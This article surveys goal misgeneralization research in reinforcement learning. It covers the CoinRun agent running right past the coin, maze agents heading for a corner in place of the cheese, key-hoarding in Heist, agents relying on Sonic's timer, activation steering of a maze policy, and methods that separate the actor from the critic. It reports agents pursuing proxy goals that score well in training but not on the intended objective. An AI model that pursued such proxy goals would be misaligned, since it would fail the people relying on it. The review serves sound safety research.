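Without the first, the agent tends to memorize sequences of actions that fail completely in a new level. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a borderline case in a small grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved the task in training without learning to seek the goal. Since nothing in the layout varied, it is hard to say whether such an agent has learned a proxy goal or just one route.

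The second condition is necessary because an agent that does well in training must have learned to pursue something that correlates with the reward there. Langosco and colleagues consider both conditions weak, because most real tasks need varied training and most complex environments contain proxies. The conditions are not sufficient, however, because CoinRun met both and an agent that learned to collect coins would have earned just as much in training. The researchers argue that the inductive bias of the network and the training algorithm determines which goal the agent learns.

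They expect a proxy to have the advantage when it relies on simpler features or is denser, meaning that it gives the agent something to pursue more often than the intended goal does. They compare this with evolution, which selects for reproduction but produced humans who care more about things like food and love than about the number of their descendants. jbkjr and Langosco suggested in 2021 that CoinRun's proxy is simple in terms of actions, since the agent only has to move as far right as possible.

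The coin is also off screen for most of a long level, so even an agent that seeks the coin has to run right until it appears. Its rule would be "run right, and if you see a coin, go to it". In ordinary levels the coin is to the right, so the second half of that rule rarely changes what the agent does, and training puts little pressure on the agent to learn it.

Running right also earns reward early in training. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) reports that on CoinRun's easy setting, a policy that picks actions at random has a normalized score of −0.41 on training levels and −0.34 on unseen ones, or returns of about 3.0 and 3.3 out of 10. The blind policy earns 5, probably by moving right. Ordinary agents in the same study reached only about 5.7 after 8 million training steps. Agents may therefore learn to move right before they learn much from the screen. These scores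 don't prove that agents learn in that order, but that order would help explain why the coin never became important.

Some alignment researchers find the result unsurprising if one thinks of reward as a form of selection. Training keeps whatever computations led to rewarded actions, and both "go to the coin" and "go right" did. On this view, the reward was compatible with several policies and training settled on one of them, so the agent never received the coin as a goal that it later misunderstood. The same view can be put in causal terms. In the game, moving right leads to the coin and the coin leads to the reward, but a network that leaves out the coin predicts the reward equally well and has less to represent.

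The selection view explains why running right was possible, but it doesn't predict which policy training will produce. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in more than 100 ways and tested each in over 250 unfamiliar environments to see whether their behaviour could be predicted from the training procedure.

### A correct reward and the wrong behaviour

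The reward function in CoinRun was correct, although an agent that skips the coin looks like the product of a badly written one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses CoinRun as its example of an agent going wrong under a correct reward function, because the agent is rewarded if and only if it collects the coin.

If the designers had instead rewarded the agent for every step to the right, it would run past the coin in the same way and earn the maximum reward. That would be reward misspecification, also known as specification gaming, in which the agent does something unwanted that scores well. In goal misgeneralization, the agent scores badly on the reward it was trained with. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two by measuring the return on levels with a moved coin, even when the behaviour on screen is identical.

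Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is the reward they write down, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does. The ideal and design objectives differ in specification gaming but agree in CoinRun, where both concern the coin and the agent's behaviour does not match either.

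One could object that the designers' specification includes the training levels as well as the reward function, and that it was incomplete because no level showed that the coin mattered more than the end of the course. Shah and colleagues accept much of this and call the feedback in such cases underspecified, not incorrect. The distinction matters because it calls for a different fix. Rewriting CoinRun's reward function would change nothing, but both teams found that moving the coin in some training levels made the agents far more likely to go for it.

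### Whether the agent has a goal

Neither team claims that the agent internally represents the right-hand end and plans how to get there, although the word "goal" suggests this. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not show mesa-optimization, in which a network learns to perform its own optimization. Shah and colleagues also use "goal" only for what the behaviour is consistent with, and they do not require an internal representation or desire.

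To give the word a testable meaning, Langosco and colleagues borrowed a method that compares two explanations of an agent's path through an environment, written τ. One explanation is that an "agent" was pursuing some reward R. The other is that a "device" was following some fixed rule d without pursuing anything. Each possible reward and each possible rule gets a weight η in advance, and the probability of the path under each explanation is a weighted sum:

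p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt is greater than p_dev on average over the paths it takes.

The researchers tested this on a 20 by 20 grid. Under the agent explanation, every accessible cell was equally likely to be the goal, and the agent moved towards the goal with some rate of random error. Under the device explanation, the moves followed some rule based only on the type of cell directly ahead. They constructed four kinds of path and calculated how well each explanation fitted them. In the table, a lower number means a better fit.

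| Path | Agent, −log p | Device, −log p | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random until it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

As the definition requires, the method classified the path to the old location as goal-directed and the wandering path as not goal-directed. However, the researchers wrote both paths themselves to represent the two cases, and they did not apply the method to the CoinRun agent. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that it is hard to choose sensible weights for the possible goals.

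The result would also depend on which rules count as devices. In the grid, a device can see only one cell ahead. A device that could see the whole CoinRun screen might follow the rule "run right, and jump if something is in the way", which would explain much of what the agent does without referring to a goal. The permeable wall makes this explanation more plausible, because an agent trying to reach the end of the level would have had a reason to stop there, but this one kept going. It behaved more like an agent moving in a direction than one heading for a destination, so Langosco and colleagues list the behaviour as a "directional" proxy.

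The definition's other condition, low reward, is also imprecise. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but not low reward. This matters in CoinRun because the agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested still reached the coin in 59% of levels. That is lower than the near-perfect scores on ordinary levels but higher than the score of a script that receives no visual input.

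Shah and colleagues proposed a definition that does not depend on reinforcement learning and adds the requirement that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. They take this to mean that a small amount of further training would get it to do so. Otherwise, they would call the failure one of capability. The CoinRun agent probably meets this requirement, because it can already run, jump and avoid enemies in levels where the coin has been moved, and a comparable agent in the ACE study improved after only 100,000 further steps with a reward that pointed to the coin.

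## Corners, colours and key counts: proxy goals in mazes

CoinRun's fixed coin was part of the benchmark from the start, but Procgen's Maze generator puts the cheese at a random spot. Langosco and colleagues therefore added regularities to maze games, trained agents on the altered levels, and then removed or reversed the pattern to see how the agents behaved. They ran three of these experiments alongside CoinRun, with the same kind of network and the same training algorithm.

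Researchers who plant a regularity can choose which proxy goal is available and test whether ordinary training leads an agent to it. They can't learn from these experiments how often generators contain such regularities by accident. They also can't estimate how often agents come to rely on one, because they were looking for failures and chose set-ups likely to produce them.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose proposal inspired the first maze experiment, anticipated this difficulty. He wrote that if an experimenter makes two goals coincide exactly in training, nobody should be very surprised when the agent learns the unintended one. He hoped for an environment natural enough to show that the problem also arises outside artificial set-ups. His earlier list of ideas, *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, had suggested looking for what is now called goal misgeneralization.

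### Cheese in the corner

In Hubinger's example, an agent learns to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow marks the exit. It then faces a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. An agent that went to the arrow would still be good at solving mazes but would be using that skill to reach the marker instead of the exit. Langosco and colleagues reversed the roles, making an object the intended goal and a location the proxy.

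*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. In the training levels, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was placed at random in the test levels, the agent ignored it and went to the upper right corner.

The regularity concerns position, as in CoinRun, but reaching the corner of a maze takes more than running and jumping to the right. The route differs in every level and may lead left or down before it leads up. An agent that still reaches the corner of an unfamiliar maze has clearly kept its ability to navigate.

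The maze corner also complicates the idea that agents learned CoinRun's proxy because it is simple in terms of actions. The 2021 post by jbkjr and Langosco applied that idea to the corner too, but no single action leads there, because the right move depends on the walls. The corner may instead be easier to learn because the agent doesn't have to find the cheese in the image. The later paper calls the corner a "location" proxy.

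### A gem or a line

In the second experiment, the generator placed a yellow diagonal line at a random spot in each maze, and the agent learned to reach it. Because the line moved, the agent could not rely on a fixed location. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent could match either the colour or the shape of its old goal. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to get to the gem. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner.

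The experiment adds an ambiguity between two visual cues, and position favours neither. The reward function did not cover gems or red lines, so neither choice was a mistake by that measure. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted lines rather than gems.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the comparison between the line and the gem was uneven. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, which made the line disappear about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the line.

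To remove these differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colours. They also fixed the maze at 5 by 5 cells and removed dead ends, so that neither object could block the way to the other. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, and they trained more than 1,000 agents.

The first agent again preferred the yellow gem to the red line. So did most of 100 agents that differed only in their training seeds, though several had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line.

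The explanation lies in how the agent receives colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line in either grid. Against a black background, the objects look like this:

| Object | Red grid | Green grid | Blue grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | visible | visible | invisible |
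| Yellow gem | visible | visible | invisible |
| Red line | visible | invisible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible | invisible |

An agent that relies on the green grid can't see the red line, so it goes to the gem. If the line is green instead, the agent sees both objects, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the agents that chose the line were of this kind. Since the line and the gem are equally bright in the green grid, such an agent presumably responds to shape. The apparent preference for colour over shape would then come largely from which grid the agent happened to use.

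To check this, the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines explained 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line, which partly supports the explanation. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned to look for lines.

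In the same study, an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time because it was in the way. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore treated 80% as a full preference in their mazes. This baseline doesn't carry over directly to the original 89%, which came from different mazes and excluded some unavoidable contacts.

They also looked for rare outcomes by training 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the seed. Only one agent was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A researcher who trained only a few agents would probably not find one like this.

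### When shape wins

Newer maze experiments suggest the opposite about colour and shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, agents learned to reach one of twelve objects, each with one of three colours and one of four shapes, in 8 by 8 mazes. Some agents then trained again with a different object. The researchers tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

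Shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour. The cross carried over most strongly, and black carried over least. These agents saw images of 128 by 128 pixels, four times as many pixels as in Procgen, which may have made shapes easier to recognize. The studies also used different colours and mazes, so we can't tell whether image size was the cause. Together, the studies give little support to a general rule that agents prefer colour.

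The choices were fairly consistent all the same. The researchers gave each object a score s for each agent and modelled the probability that the agent picks object A over object B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If A's score is higher by 1, for example, the agent picks A about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require the agents' choices to follow such scores, because the agents had only been rewarded for one object at a time.

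The ranking also depended on earlier training. Agents that had switched to a new goal object still valued the colour and shape of the old one. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more in the second stage, and they learned to value the new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore produce an agent with quite different preferences.

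### Keys without chests

In the corner maze, reaching the corner was a perfect proxy because it always meant reaching the cheese. Matthew Barnett proposed a game in which a proxy would be useful but imperfect in training. The maze contains keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by walking over it and, if it has a key, opens a chest the same way. Opening a chest uses up a key and is the only way to earn a reward.

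Barnett suggested making chests plentiful and keys scarce in training. An agent that only pursued keys would still earn rewards, because it would keep running into chests. He compared this to the human appetite for calories, which served people well when food was scarce and can harm them now that it is abundant.

Langosco and colleagues built the game by adapting Procgen's Heist. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In a training level with four keys and eight chests, the agent can open at most four chests, and it needs every key to do so. In a test level with eight keys and four chests, the maximum is still four, but half the keys are useless.

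In the test levels, the agent made a detour to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. This lowered its discounted return, because later rewards count for less. Sometimes the agent also tried to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. It could spend the rest of the episode on this while chests remained unopened. Its average return on the test levels was much lower than on the training levels.

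Here the regularity is the ratio of keys to chests, and the proxy, collecting keys, is a necessary step towards the reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because they are a denser goal than opened chests. They describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests".

That description is looser than the one for the corner maze, and the evidence is mostly the agent's observed routes. Barnett had proposed comparing the trained agent with two hand-written ones, one playing perfectly for keys and the other for chests. This would help settle whether the agent valued keys for themselves or had just learned to go for keys first and chests afterwards. Its attempts to reach the inventory suggest that it valued keys for themselves, since a learned order of keys and then chests would not include them.

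### Inside the maze agent

Watching an agent can't settle whether it has one goal or several, so Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of a maze network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Langosco and colleagues had trained fifteen such networks, each with cheese placed in a different-sized square region at the top right. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the one trained with cheese anywhere in a 5 by 5 region. The networks trained with cheese only in the corner or in a 2 by 2 region did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 by 5 squares, so there was less of a choice between cheese and corner to explain.

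The researchers focused on the decision square, the point in a maze where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the top right corner. They collected 5,239 runs in mazes with a decision square and cheese outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of these runs. In others, it passed the turning and continued towards the corner.

Mini and colleagues could partly predict whether the agent would go for the cheese from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between those two squares. A statistical model using these distances was correct in 82.4% of cases, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance grew. The effect of the straight-line distance from the decision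 square is surprising, because the agent can't walk through walls, and the researchers were less sure of it than of the effect of the number of steps.

They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It contains 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. By eye, they found eleven channels whose values were high where the cheese was. To test whether these channels influenced the agent's choices, they replaced their values with those recorded in another maze:

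- If the cheese in the other maze was in the same place, the agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 11% of 200 mazes.
- If the cheese was somewhere else, it changed in 40%.

The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly through the location of the cheese, though the 11% shows that they carry other information too.

Mini and colleagues could also steer the agent without further training. Raising a single activation in one of these channels, out of 32,768 in the layer, often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked less well for targets far from the route to the top right corner. Changing all eleven channels worked slightly better, but moving the cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

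A second method compared the layer's values with and without the cheese in the maze. The difference between the two is a "cheese vector", and the researchers added a multiple α of it to the layer as the agent played:

new values = old values + α · (values with cheese − values without cheese)

With α = −1, the agent became much less likely to head for the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Setting α = +1 had little effect. A similar vector for the top right corner came from comparing a maze with a copy in which the reachable path extended further up. Adding this vector drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector made the agent ignore the cheese and go to the corner.

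Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues "multiple context-dependent goals". The separate effects of the two vectors support this and count against the idea that the agent has only learned "go to the corner". The evidence for a cheese goal is stronger than for a corner goal, because the researchers found specific channels for the cheese but only an overall effect for the corner.

But "goal" may be too strong a word for what the channels contain. They could encode the cheese's location for the rest of the network to use without making the agent want the cheese. Editing the channels would redirect the agent whether they encode a goal or only a location, and subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese, which fits the location reading well. The agent's behaviour at decision squares is also compatible with a single rule that weighs the cheese against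 the corner by distance, and the experiments can't easily distinguish such a rule from two competing goals.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to other agents. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* applied the approach to Heist, where an agent may need up to three keys before it can reach the gem. Heist's generator always uses the keys in the same order (blue, green, red), so the agent may not have to choose between them. In a different game, Craftax, *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* found no sign that the agent represented its goals in a form that linear probes could read, and steering with the probes' vectors did not make it pursue other goals. Changing the network's weights worked better.

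## Timers, scoreboards and level length as cues

In CoinRun and the mazes, the agents relied on where the goal usually was. An agent can also rely on parts of the image that have no effect on the game, such as a clock or the background colour. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) named this observational overfitting in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent links reward to these features and does worse in levels where they look different.

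### The scoreboard in Sonic

Song and colleagues' main example comes from a benchmark based on the platform game Sonic the Hedgehog. People designed its levels by hand, so it is a comparison case, not a level generator. The benchmark has 47 training levels and rewards the agent for moving further to the right. They trained agents until they reached a reward of 5,000, then tested them from various starting positions in 11 unseen levels.

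They also made saliency maps, which colour the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the timer in the top left corner and background objects such as clouds. Both correlate with progress through a level. The game is deterministic, so an agent that repeats the same actions is always in the same place at the same time, and the timer shows how far it has got. The background slides backwards as the character moves forward, so it carries similar information.

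To test how well an agent could do with the clock alone, Song and colleagues trained one that saw only the scoreboard. It also reached 5,000. Because the agent couldn't see platforms or enemies, it can only have learned which button to press at each scoreboard reading. Like Brute on Atari, it memorized a sequence of actions, but here a neural network used the timer to track its place in the sequence.

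They then did the reverse and covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. The average score on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for the smaller of two networks and from 1,130 to 1,250 for the deeper one. These gains are modest but probably real, since the standard deviation between runs was 40. The agents still scored far below 5,000, although the different starting positions make training and test scores hard to compare directly. With the clock hidden, an agent could still recognize a training level by its scenery.

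### Useful and decorative features

Song and colleagues turned the Sonic example into a model in which only the decoration changes between levels. The agent's observation in a level with parameter θ is

φ_θ(s) = h( f(s), g_θ(s) )

Here s is the true state of the game, such as the positions of the character and the monsters. The function f maps s to the useful part of the image in the same way in every level, while g_θ maps s to the decorative part in a way that varies between levels. The function h combines the two parts. The underlying game never changes, so a policy that ignores the decoration earns the same return in every level and has no generalization gap.

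Suppose the state is a single number s and the best action is −s. The agent sees a useful number equal to s and a decorative number equal to c·s, where c depends on the level. It multiplies the two by weights k₁ and k₂ and adds the results. Because the decorative number also depends on s, it can show the state as accurately as the useful number within a single level, so the agent may learn to rely on it.

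In a training level with c = 1, any weights k₁ and k₂ that sum to −1 work perfectly. Gradient descent starting from zero updates both weights equally, so each ends at −½. In a new level with c = −1, the two terms cancel and the agent does nothing. If the agent had trained on both levels, only k₁ = −1 and k₂ = 0 would have worked in both.

Song and colleagues studied a larger version of this problem, the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control task in which the state changes linearly and the cost is quadratic. Their agent received 100 useful inputs and 1,000 decorative ones. For a one-step version, they proved that gradient descent cannot remove the decorative component. In experiments with the full version, the generalization gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of decorative inputs. Adding more linear layers reduced the gap, even though a stack of linear layers can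 represent only what a single layer can.

They also built images for simulated control tasks, with one half useful and the other decorative. The ranking of three convolutional networks on unseen levels was the same as in CoinRun, and the largest did best. In a memorization test on the linear control task, the networks saw only the decorative half:

- The smallest network, with about 600,000 parameters, could memorize 30 levels but not 50.
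- The middle one, with 622,000, could memorize 2 but not 5.
- The largest, with 823,000, could not memorize even 2.

More parameters did not lead to more memorization, which Song and colleagues attribute to the structure of the larger networks. But structure did not prevent memorization in CoinRun. They trained sixteen architectures, most designed for image recognition, on 100 of its levels. All scored 9 or 10 out of 10 in training but only 2.5 to 6.5 on unseen levels.

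The model covers only features whose meaning changes between levels, and held-out seeds are a good test for those. Anything that follows the same rule in every level belongs to f by definition, so CoinRun's end wall would count as useful because it marks the coin's position in every generated level.

### Why the critic learns level length

A clock is an obvious cue for progress, but many generated games have none. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that in ordinary training the critic can push an agent to find substitutes.

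Two levels of Procgen's Ninja opened with the same arrangement of character, bombs and platform, but one had a black background and the other a blue one. The best action in both was to move right. A trained agent finished the first level in 24 steps and the second in 50. Reaching the mushroom at the end of a level gives a reward of 10, and the discount is 0.999 per step, so the correct value at the start is about 9.76 in the short level and 9.51 in the long one.

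Training penalizes the squared difference between the critic's estimate and the actual discounted return. If the estimate depended only on the arrangement of objects, both screens would get the same value, which would be wrong for at least one of them. To reduce this error, the critic must distinguish the levels, and it can use the background to do so. It can learn to assign a higher value to a black background than to a blue one, even though the colour has no effect on the game.

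In the usual PPO agent, the actor and critic share most of their layers. Training the critic changes those layers, so features that identify a level become available to the actor. The actor can then learn to link its actions to a particular background, which is useless or harmful in a new level. The actor did not need these features, because the right move was the same in both levels.

To look for this effect, Raileanu and Fergus tracked the critic's value estimate through one Ninja level. For an agent trained on 200 levels, the estimate rose almost linearly, as expected if the critic had learned how many steps remained. For an agent trained on 10,000 levels, which did better on unseen levels, the estimate showed no such linear rise.

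They also trained six agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. The agents trained on more levels had larger critic errors and higher test scores. This fits the argument but is weak evidence for it, because the number of levels could have raised both independently.

### Separating the actor from the critic

According to Raileanu and Fergus, earlier attempts to apply the obvious remedy of separate actor and critic networks failed badly on Procgen, with no progress at all in many games. The actor's learning signal is sparse and noisy, and the critic's steadier signal helps shared layers learn visual features.

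They therefore gave the actor's network a different second task, predicting the advantage of each action. Moving right in Ninja has about the same advantage whether 24 or 50 steps remain, so training on this task is less likely to make the network learn the level's length. A separate network estimated the value. They called this method DAAC.

A second method, IDAAC, also discouraged the actor's features from showing how far the episode had progressed. A small extra network, the discriminator, received the features of two screens from the same episode and estimated the probability p that the first screen came earlier. The actor's network was trained to minimize

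−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

This is smallest, about 0.69, when p is ½ and the discriminator does no better than chance. At p = 0.9 it is about 1.20. Training alternated between the discriminator, which learned to recover the order of the screens, and the actor's network, which learned to hide it.

Raileanu and Fergus trained agents for 25 million steps on 200 levels of each Procgen game, on the easy setting, with ten runs per game. With PPO's score set to 100, DAAC averaged 162.3 on unseen levels and IDAAC 163.7. Hiding the order of the screens added only 1.4 points, well within the variation between runs, so most of the gain over PPO came from the separate networks and the advantage prediction. Phasic policy gradient, an earlier algorithm that separates the two objectives differently, scored 152.2 on unseen levels but beat IDAAC on the training levels, 144.5 to 132.2.

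Ablations support this. Removing the separate value network, or predicting the value in place of the advantage, made agents worse in most games. The results also differed a lot from game to game:

| Game | PPO, training | PPO, unseen | IDAAC, training | IDAAC, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninja | 7.3 | 5.9 | 8.9 | 6.8 |
| CoinRun | 9.4 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| BigFish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 21.8 | 18.5 |
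| Plunder | 6.1 | 5.2 | 24.6 | 23.3 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 5.6 |

In BigFish and Plunder, the agents also learned the training levels far better, so less memorization can't fully explain the improvement. In Maze, the gap between training and test scores nearly closed, but mainly because the training score fell. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that they have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting the advantage helps, and that ignoring the remaining steps will not suit every problem.

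IDAAC also does not stop an agent from exploiting features that are the same in every level. The IDAAC paper notes that the goal in Ninja is always to the right, and an actor that has learned this needs no information about individual levels. IDAAC's score of 9.4 in CoinRun could come from an agent that runs right and ignores the coin.

### How much the actor should know

*DRED* (2024) directly measures how much a network's features reveal about the current level, using a classifier that predicts the level from the last layer shared by the actor and critic. The paper proves that this layer holds at least as much information about the level as the agent's actions do. A high measurement is therefore a warning sign, but the actor may not use everything the layer contains.

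*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* connects the measurement to the generalization gap. Let I be the mutual information between the actor's features and the identity of the training level, n the number of training levels, and B a constant such that no return is larger than B/2 in size. Then

gap ≤ √( 2B² · I / n )

For a game worth 10 points, B is 20. With 200 training levels, features that identify the level exactly have I = ln 200, or about 5.3, and the bound is about 4.6 points. If the features carry no information about the level, the bound is zero. Agents usually can't rely only on such features, because the best action often depends on details that differ between levels.

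When the study gave PPO agents on Procgen separate networks, the actor's features carried 20% less information about the level than shared features had, and the critic's carried 35% more, as Raileanu and Fergus would expect. But the separated actor's features also carried 37% more information about the value of a situation, and such information need not identify the level. Earlier findings on how value information relates to generalization also conflict. Some researchers improved generalization by passing value information to the actor, while others found that agents with less accurate critics generalized better.

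Researchers also disagree about whether a critic that memorizes levels does any harm. Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it is not a serious problem in PPO, because training uses the critic only on situations the agent has already met, where an accurate estimate helps the actor. The two positions are compatible if the damage comes from the layers the actor and critic share rather than from memorization itself.

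They then changed only the actor's side, using a method called CLOP. It adds a step after the last convolutional layer, which outputs a grid of numbers where each position describes a region of the screen. The step runs only during training. It visits the positions in random order and, with a fixed probability, swaps all the numbers at each one with those at a neighbouring position. An enemy may therefore appear slightly out of place but remains recognizable.

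CLOP reduced the gap between scores on training and unseen levels by 30% on average across Procgen, but the gap grew in Leaper. In CaveFlyer, Ninja and Plunder, CLOP agents scored lower than ordinary PPO agents on both kinds of level, so the smaller gap in those games is not an improvement. Compared with seven other methods, including IDAAC, CLOP had the best score on unseen levels in seven of the sixteen games. CLOP's small local swaps would not disturb a level-wide pattern such as the goal being at the right-hand end.

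A more recent approach directly gives the critic information that distinguishes the levels. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, start from Raileanu and Fergus's observation that the same screen can have different values in different levels. A critic that can't tell the levels apart can only predict an average of those values, which distorts the advantages.

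Suppose an easy level has three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, and a hard level has three with rewards of 0.4, 0.2 and 0. An agent that picks at random averages 0.9 in the easy level and 0.2 in the hard one, so a critic shared between them estimates 0.55. Every action in the easy level beats that estimate, so the update makes even the worst one more likely, whereas the best action in the hard level falls below it and becomes less likely. These errors cancel out on average for any fixed policy, but training changes the policy after each batch, and Liu and colleagues show that the policy's path can be much less direct.

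Liu and colleagues' solution was to give the level number to the critic but not the actor. On 600 unseen levels of each Procgen game, two versions of this critic raised the combined normalized score by 21.2% and 40.8% over the shared critic. They attribute the gain to better-centred updates. They do not claim that the actor learned fewer details of individual levels, but the results suggest that giving the critic the level number need not harm the actor's performance on other levels.

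### The velocity squares in CoinRun

In the first version of CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues painted two small squares in the upper left corner of the screen, one showing the character's horizontal velocity and the other its vertical velocity. The agent needs to know its velocity to time its jumps, and a single frame does not show it. The agent could also get this information from several recent frames shown at once or from a network with memory. Agents learned adequately with all three methods, but they learned fastest and generalized best with the painted squares.

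The original CoinRun displayed the agent's velocity as squares in the corner of the image. Cobbe and colleagues left these out of Procgen's version and reported that this made the game significantly harder. They still gave agents a single frame by default, because agents with four frames or a memory did about as well across the whole benchmark.

The squares were legitimate state information, not a shortcut, because they meant the same thing in every level and even a perfect player would need the velocity they showed. Sonic's timer meets neither condition, because a reading of 20 seconds corresponds to a different place in each level and a good player can ignore the timer.

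Some timers are relevant to the task. The one in Plunder ends the episode when it runs out and skips forward whenever the player fires, so a good player has to watch it. Jumper displays a compass showing the direction and distance to the carrot. The compass is accurate in every level, but an agent that follows it has little reason to learn what a carrot looks like. If a designer made the compass point away from the carrot, the agent would probably still follow it.

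### What saliency maps can establish

Saliency maps can help researchers find features that an agent may rely on. In Sonic, the maps highlighted a clock that a researcher might never have suspected from watching the agent play. But researchers can't tell from the map alone what the network uses a highlighted region for, or how the agent would behave if that region looked different.

A map that highlights only small areas of the screen doesn't show that a policy is good either. Bertoin and Rachelson compared maps of the regions that were important to several versions of their agent. Ordinary PPO agents focused on small areas, as the full CLOP agents did, but scored lower. The researchers concluded that good decisions depend on how the network combines the pixels, which these maps don't show.

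Hiding a feature gives stronger evidence that an agent uses it than a saliency map does. But in both scoreboard experiments, Song and colleagues trained new agents under the changed conditions, so neither result shows how much the original agents relied on the clock. A researcher could test this by altering the clock while a trained agent plays and checking whether its actions change.

Low scores after masking are harder to interpret. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites saliency maps as evidence that strong Atari agents may rely on spurious visual features. When those features were masked, a standard DQN agent, which learns a value for each action, scored almost nothing in a million steps. Agents may normally depend on shortcuts, or the masks may have hidden something they needed to play. The Sonic result does not have this ambiguity, because scores on unseen levels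 rose when the scoreboard was removed, and hiding something necessary would have lowered them.

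## Tests that go beyond unseen levels from the same generator

Unseen levels from the training generator share all its regularities, so a good score on them can't show whether an agent depends on one. Testing for this requires levels that the generator would rarely or never produce. These can come from human designers or another generator, from the same generator with a parameter changed, from a search for levels on which the agent fails, or from an edit to one feature of an ordinary level. Editing one feature can show that the agent depends on it, but only if someone has already thought to test that feature. The other tests can reveal a dependence that nobody suspected, but they don't identify its cause.

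### Levels from another source

Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, trained agents on generated levels of four arcade games and tested them on human-designed levels. In Zelda, the player fetches a key and leaves through a door while avoiding or killing enemies. In Solarfox, the player collects gems under fire. In Frogs, the player crosses roads and rivers, and in Boulderdash, the player gathers at least ten gems among falling boulders before leaving. Each game came with five human-made levels.

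The researchers wrote a generator for each game after studying those levels. The Frogs generator puts the player in the lowest free row and the goal in the highest, and makes each row in between a road, a river or forest. The Solarfox generator starts the player in the middle, draws a pattern of gems on part of the map and repeats it over the rest. A difficulty setting between 0 and 1 controls how many dangerous or collectable objects there are and how complex the layout is. The generators can produce around 10⁸ different levels at low difficulty and 10²⁴ at high difficulty.

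Justesen and colleagues compared four ways of training:

- on a single human-made level;
- on four human-made levels;
- on generated levels of a fixed difficulty, with a new level in every episode;
- on generated levels whose difficulty rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss, which they call progressive training.

Because of the compute required, only Zelda received all four. The learning algorithm was an actor-critic method like PPO, but without PPO's limit on update size.

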